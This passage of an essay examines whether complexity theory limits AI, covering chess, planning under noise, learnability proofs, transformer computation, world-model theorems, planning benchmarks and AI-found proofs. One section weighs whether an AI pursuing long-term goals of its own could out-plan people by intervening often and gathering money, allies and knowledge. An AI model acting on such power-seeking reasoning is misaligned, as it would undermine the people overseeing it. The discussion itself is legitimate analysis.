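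Small advantages on a task can also bring large rewards. In a race, the fastest runner wins the prize even if the margin is a hundredth of a second. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((2882 - 3358)/400)), or 94 percent per game. If one ignores draws, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time. Advantages accumulate within a game too. A player who makes a fatal mistake on 1 percent of moves has a 67 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without one, compared with 45 percent for a player who makes one on 2 percent of moves.

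Gains that an agent can reinvest grow even faster. An investor who earns 8 percent a year has 47 times the original sum after 50 years, while one who earns 7 percent has 29 times. But gains compound only while the opportunities last. A delivery company that already plans its routes within 0.05 percent of the optimum can cut its mileage by at most another 0.05 percent, however good its next program is.

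Complexity theorists can rightly answer some of this by pointing out that certain useful tasks are hard in practice too. Breaking a well-designed code is the clearest case, and it allows no partial success. Someone who has tried a trillionth of the keys has learned almost nothing about the message. A common key size allows 2^128 keys, and trying them all would take about ten million years even at 10^24 keys a second. Naam's claim about shrinking returns is correct here. Simulating molecules exactly is similar, because describing 50 two-state particles can take 2^50 numbers, or about 10^15, and each further particle doubles that. Chemists use approximations, which work well for many molecules but not all.

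Even these cases limit an agent less firmly than Adams suggests. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet, although Adams writes that serious people mostly do not expect AI to defeat cryptography. A problem can reliably confine an AI only if the instances actually used are hard and the AI's goals depend on solving them.

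### People face the same limits

The theorems about hard problems apply to human brains as much as to computers, unless brains can do something that no computer can. The theorems therefore limit how close any agent can get to the optimum, but not how far apart two agents can be. If 100 is the best possible score on some task, a person could still score 60 and a machine 95 even if no efficient method always reaches 100. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-complete problems efficiently. The robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

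The closer people already come to the optimum, the less a machine can improve on them. People who draw a tour by eye through a few dozen points typically come within about 10 percent of the shortest one, so no machine could shorten their tours by much more than 9 percent. Most adults play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them.

Harder problems tend to leave more room for improvement. People have not found perfect play in Go, which is one reason programs could overtake them by such a margin that the world's top player now takes a handicap against them. If planning and inference were easy, people might already be close to the optimum, and a machine could do little better. The intractability of these problems is therefore, if anything, evidence that an advanced AI could do much better than people, but it is weak evidence because a problem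 may be so hard that neither people nor AI can make any progress on it.

### Planning far ahead in a noisy world

Chance sets a different limit on the advantage of better planning. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI will be very capable but will not take over the world by out-planning people over the long term. They compared strategy to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but neither does much better than the seasonal average for a date several months away. They expected an AI's extra skill in business and politics to matter less the further ahead it planned, so people using AI tools for short-term tasks could compete with an AI that pursued long-term goals of its own.

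This argument does not depend on computational hardness, and noise makes some planning problems easier. Suppose an agent can foresee only 90 percent as much about each future month as about the month before it. Looking 44 months ahead, it can foresee less than 1 percent as much as it can about the present. Noise of this kind acts like a discount on future rewards, so an agent loses almost nothing because long-range planning is intractable.

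In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts used pinball as an example of such unpredictability. Each bounce off a round bumper multiplies any error in the ball's predicted position by about five. An error the size of an atom grows to the size of the bumper after about 12 bounces, so no intelligence could predict the game much further than that.

Yet good pinball players keep a ball in play for a long time. They catch it on a flipper, let it come to rest and aim the next shot, which removes the accumulated error. Gwern quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." An agent does not need to predict far ahead if it can intervene often. It can also pursue a distant goal by collecting money, allies or knowledge that would be useful in almost any future.

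Short-term advantages can also add up to a long-term one. If two firms start at the same size and one grows 1 percent more each month, it will be about 3.3 times as large as the other after ten years, even if it never plans beyond the current month. Barak and Edelman could reply that the slower firm can buy the same short-term tools. That may not be enough if people slow those tools down. If a person has to understand and approve each decision, and the other firm's AI makes a thousand decisions in that time, the slower firm falls behind even though neither can predict further ahead than the other.

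## Whether the results limit systems that learn

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Nobody programs a planning or inference algorithm into it. Several researchers argue that complexity theory limits such systems more tightly than it limits agents in general, either because learning is intractable or because a trained network does too little computation for each token.

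### Learning human behaviour from data

Engineers who try to learn human-like behaviour from examples face an intractable problem, according to van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can draw as many error-free examples as desired and use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with something a person might do in it. For each situation there is a set B_s of human-like behaviours within a larger set B of possible ones. The engineer has room for a program of at most K bits, and must find a program A of that size for which

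Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than the inverse of some polynomial in n. For example, it could be 1/n^2, which is 0.0001 for n = 100. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. An instance supplies random pairs of an n-bit string x and a single bit y, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of that size predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. A fast learning method would make it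 easy:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and run the learning method on the samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance".

If the learning method's margin is 0.01, for example, 100,000 fresh samples are enough to tell a program that is right 51 percent of the time from one that is right 50 percent of the time, with an error rate below one in a thousand.

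Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. They attribute the apparent successes of language models to easy tests. They also argue that engineers could not build human-like cognition one ability at a time, because a tractable way to build and assemble the parts would be a tractable way to build the whole.

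Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses no facts about people. The reduction needs a learning method that works for every distribution an efficient program can sample from, but the engineer's method only has to work for human behaviour. If the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, replaced human behaviour in the proof, it would follow that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. A similar substitution would lead to the false conclusion that no computer can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete.

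Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty, since real engineers have worse data than the imaginary one. But the imaginary engineer must also handle distributions that have nothing to do with people, which makes the task harder. Van Rooij has defended the result by stressing that the proof covers only distributions that an efficient program can sample from. Guerzhoy answers that these still include strings of symbols no person would produce. Van Rooij and Guest stand by their conclusion, and in 2026 they again described AI systems as decoys.

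The paper's premises also imply that such a theorem cannot be about human behaviour alone. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm generates human behaviour, and they allow it to run in polynomial time. A "learning method" that ignored the data and printed that algorithm would be fast and always right. Nobody knows how to write this method, but because it exists, learning can be intractable only over a range of possible distributions. Repairing the proof would require describing a range of human-like distributions and showing that it contains hard cases.

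Guerzhoy considers encryption as one way to do this. People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and nobody can learn to predict the encrypted messages if the data omit the key. But if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become easy, and if someone removes those steps on purpose, the problem is no longer a natural one. A proof would also have to deal with the assumptions built into a learning method. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same local filters everywhere in an image, which suits photographs but would be useless for arbitrary data. These objections do not show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that they do.

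Guerzhoy later added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language, he points out, so if producing them is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. An undated forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, accepts the second possibility. It argues that in an infinite universe even a very unlikely event happens somewhere, and that observers exist only in the places where it did. The post concludes that engineers will have to copy the human brain, because designing a general intelligence from scratch would take too long.

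A commenter replied that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows, and is a bad guide to the difficulty of reaching one fixed level of intelligence. This reply also weakens Guerzhoy's dilemma, since the problem evolution solved may again have been an easy case. The post's prediction has not held up well either, because engineers built the AI systems that proved open conjectures in 2026 without copying a brain.

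### Patterns that are too hard to learn

Cryptography supplies data that no efficient method can learn from. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a random seed of 256 bits into a string of a million bits that no efficient program can tell from coin tosses. A predictor with unlimited time could read the first few hundred bits, try all 2^256 seeds and predict the rest.

Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, analyzes efficient models that learn from such strings. On the usual training score, which is measured in bits and is better when lower, a perfect predictor averages 256, while a model that treats every bit as a fair coin flip scores a million. Fortnow proves that any efficient model that scores at least as well as the coin-flip model must be almost identical to it. The proof assumes that the model never gives a string a probability extremely close to zero, which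 is normally true of neural networks.

Even the best efficient learner therefore misses the pattern completely and falls 999,744 bits short of the perfect predictor. Fortnow thinks machine learning generally handles a complicated world this way, by learning the patterns it can compute quickly and representing everything else as random.

### The work done for each token

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) derives a limit from the amount of computation a trained model does. Most language models are transformers, which compare every token in their input with every other. If the input has N tokens and the model represents each as a list of d numbers, the comparisons take about N^2 × d operations, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka found that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt.

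Their theorem is that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task that takes n^3 steps or more, where n is less than N. In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems solvable in n^3 steps are not solvable in n^2. They conclude that language models cannot do such tasks reliably, and that one model cannot check another's answers to them.

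The hierarchy theorem guarantees only that some problems of this kind exist, and only for sufficiently large inputs. When n is 17, n^3 is 4,913, far less than 109 billion. Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's examples, also doesn't support its argument. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the usual method takes about n^3 multiplications, but a prompt that lists their entries has at least 2n^2 tokens. With n = 1,000, the task takes a billion multiplications, while a transformer reading the prompt makes at least four trillion comparisons, so although it may still get the product wrong, too little computation would not be the reason.

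The argument also counts only the work for a single token, but a model produces many tokens before it finishes an answer. The main limit on a single pass is its depth, since the leading models have only about a hundred layers of computation. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. For example, if it has to follow a ball under one of three cups through 10,000 swaps, it can write the ball's position after each swap, so that each pass involves one easy step.

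Fortnow generalizes the point. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a very shallow circuit can compute any such machine's next state from its current one. A network that writes out one state after another can therefore do any polynomial-time computation, and it needs to keep only the latest state. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023, under some technical assumptions, that transformers that can generate polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

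Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write many tokens before answering, escape the limit. They argue that each step still performs the same bounded amount of computation, but this does not matter if each step is easy. They also argue, correctly, that some tasks need more tokens than any model can produce, such as writing out an exponentially long plan of 2^100 moves.

Many tasks that seem to need this much work can be done with less. Sikka and Sikka say that checking whether a tour of 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about 10^17 tours, if the checker can't use shortcuts. A dynamic programming method published in 1962 is guaranteed to find the shortest tour in about 20^2 × 2^20 steps, or 400 million, which takes an ordinary computer seconds at most. A model that can run code only needs to write the program. Fortnow gives the simpler example of multiplying large numbers,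 which neural networks do badly by themselves but easily with a few lines of code.

The theorems about planning, inference and games still apply to a model that can write notes and run code, but the amount of computation it does per token adds no further limit.

### Long tasks and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that handles long tasks well must have learned how its environment works. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed laws, and that the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 - δ times the best possible chance.

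Anyone who can watch such an agent choose can then work out the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) )

For P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101, and 0.0075 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. With δ = 0.9, the bound for n = 10,001 is 0.022.

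The method asks the agent to choose between two goals that it cannot achieve together. As a simplified example, suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot succeeds in opening a stiff door. The observer lets it choose between a goal that requires at most 70 successes in the next 100 attempts and a goal that requires more than 70. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, and if the two goals begin with different actions, its first action shows which it picked. The observer repeats this with other numbers to find where the robot's choice changes, which is close to the true success rate. The proof requires the robot to be competent only at a small set of such goals.

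Richens and colleagues also prove that this result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Even if such an agent always acts optimally, its choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. An agent with a finite horizon also need not have learned about very rare transitions.

They conclude that an agent must learn a model of the world to become generally competent. How well it can model its environment therefore limits what it can achieve there, and accurate models of real systems can be very hard to learn. This is a limit on knowledge rather than computation. The theorem does not show how long it takes to learn the model or to plan with it, so an agent with a perfect world model could still face an intractable planning problem.

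The agent also does not have to foresee the future, because a world model here is a list of probabilities. For example, "heads with probability 1/2" is a perfect model of a coin toss. The theorem also bears on AI researcher Yann LeCun's view, as Guerzhoy reads it, that human-level language requires world models and that language models have none. Within the theorem's assumptions, a system that reliably completes long tasks must have a world model, whether or not its engineers designed one.

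### Puzzles of increasing size

Researchers have also tested the limits of language models directly, by making a puzzle larger until the models fail. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, consists mostly of block-stacking problems. One version replaces the names of the actions with misleading words such as "attack" and "feast", so that a model cannot rely on text about blocks in its training data.

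In 2024 its creators tested several models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 63 percent of them, but under 5 percent of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 98 percent of the ordinary problems and 53 percent of the disguised ones, but only 24 percent of problems with 6 to 20 blocks. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of the problems.

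Intractability did not cause these failures. One can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which moves each block at most twice. Only finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and the test accepted longer ones. The drop on the disguised version did show that the models of 2024 were not using a general planning method, since the words make no difference to a planning program. But the misleading words, and not the planning itself, may have caused the models' errors on that version.

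In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published a similar study of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles whose size they could vary. Sikka and Sikka cite it as evidence for their own theorem. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n - 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. Models that solved small versions almost always failed completely at around ten disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, though they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

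Critics soon found faults in the study's design. Alex Lawsen pointed out that another of the puzzles, ferrying people across a river, has no solution at some of the sizes tested, so the study counted unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models. He also found that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks if he asked for a program that prints the moves rather than for the moves themselves. A later replication by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirmed that models could solve very large river crossings when a solution existed. But the models still had trouble with about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, so the limit on answer length was not the whole explanation.

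The study counted an answer as correct only if every move was right, so small error rates also produced a sudden collapse in the score. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 completes 127 moves without a mistake 88 percent of the time, 1,023 moves 36 percent of the time, and 32,767 moves almost never. This does not explain why the models gave up early, but a steep fall in the score need not reflect a steep rise in difficulty.

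The Tower of Hanoi takes exponentially many moves, yet each one is easy to find. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The puzzle tests whether a model can follow a rule for many moves rather than whether it can search.

Voting among independent runs can correct errors of that kind. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave a language model the rule, asked it for one move at a time, and had several independent runs vote on each move. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. If each run independently errs about once in a thousand moves, a majority of nine runs is wrong about once in eight trillion moves.

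Those scores were soon out of date. In November 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a recent planning competition as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the problems still lowered its score, though less than it had for earlier models. The leading models of 2026 can also write and run code, as Fortnow notes, so these puzzles no longer show a limit on what they can plan. A short program solves both the Tower of Hanoi and the block problems at any of the sizes tested.

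### Finding proofs

Mathematics is a harder test, because finding a proof is intractable in general, even when the proof is short. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. It is NP-hard because any formula F can be translated into the statement "some assignment makes F true". If that statement is true, the assignment and a check of each clause form a short proof. If it is false, it has no proof of any length, provided that the axioms are sound.

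In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how fast a machine could find such proofs. He wrote that if the number of steps grew only as fast as k or k^2, machines could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Trying every possibility is hopeless, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 symbols.

Yet in 2026 AI systems settled the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, all of which had been open for decades. The proofs are far longer than 1,000 symbols, so the systems must have avoided nearly all of the possibilities. They could do this because the proofs had structure that a trained system could exploit, with steps that can be checked and improved separately and that reuse known theorems and methods. This is consistent with proof search being NP-complete, just as SAT is NP-complete and solvers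 still handle formulas with millions of variables.

These successes do not amount to a general method. People hear about the problems AI solves and seldom about the others. In June 2026, after an AI had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points at unit distance, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no progress. That would put the success rate at the time below 1 percent. He also saw a "huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the Millennium problems, which carry million-dollar prizes from the Clay Mathematics Institute. One of the Millennium problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was settled five months later, so he overestimated the gap in at least one case, but that error does not affect his point that the successes were a small selection of the problems.

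Codes provide a cleaner test of whether anyone has a general method, because they yield true statements whose proofs are short but hard to find. One such statement is that RSA-2048, a public challenge number of 617 digits, is the product of two smaller numbers of a certain size. Its proof consists of the two factors, about 309 digits each, and a multiplication. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is far longer. A program that quickly found every short proof would have factored RSA-2048 long before it proved that conjecture, but in early December nobody had published the factors. Proofs are hard to find much more because the search lacks structure to guide it than because they are long.

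Fortnow calls a world with this combination Optiland. Its inhabitants enjoy most of the benefits that a proof of P = NP would bring, such as programs that find good schedules, designs and predictions. They also keep secure codes, which they would lose if P equalled NP. Optiland is compatible with Impagliazzo's Cryptomania, with the added condition that most instances people want to solve, other than to break codes, are manageable. That condition is an observation about the problems people have, and no theorem implies it.

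In June Fortnow wrote that AI and other advances had already brought us to Optiland, but he did not expect them to do much for the great open problems of mathematics. He later seems to have included mathematics too. "Another Step Towards Optiland", posted on 4 November on the blog *Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), opens with an old joke about the Millennium prizes, one of which is for settling P versus NP. In the joke, anyone who proved P = NP would win the other prizes too, because a computer could then find the remaining proofs. AI has begun to find such proofs, although P = NP remains unproved and is probably false.

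Optiland also depends on secure codes, and their security became less certain when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in them on 5 December. If the newer standards are as safe from these weaknesses as the companies say, Optiland can survive, but only if banks, websites and governments replace their old codes before someone else finds the same attacks.
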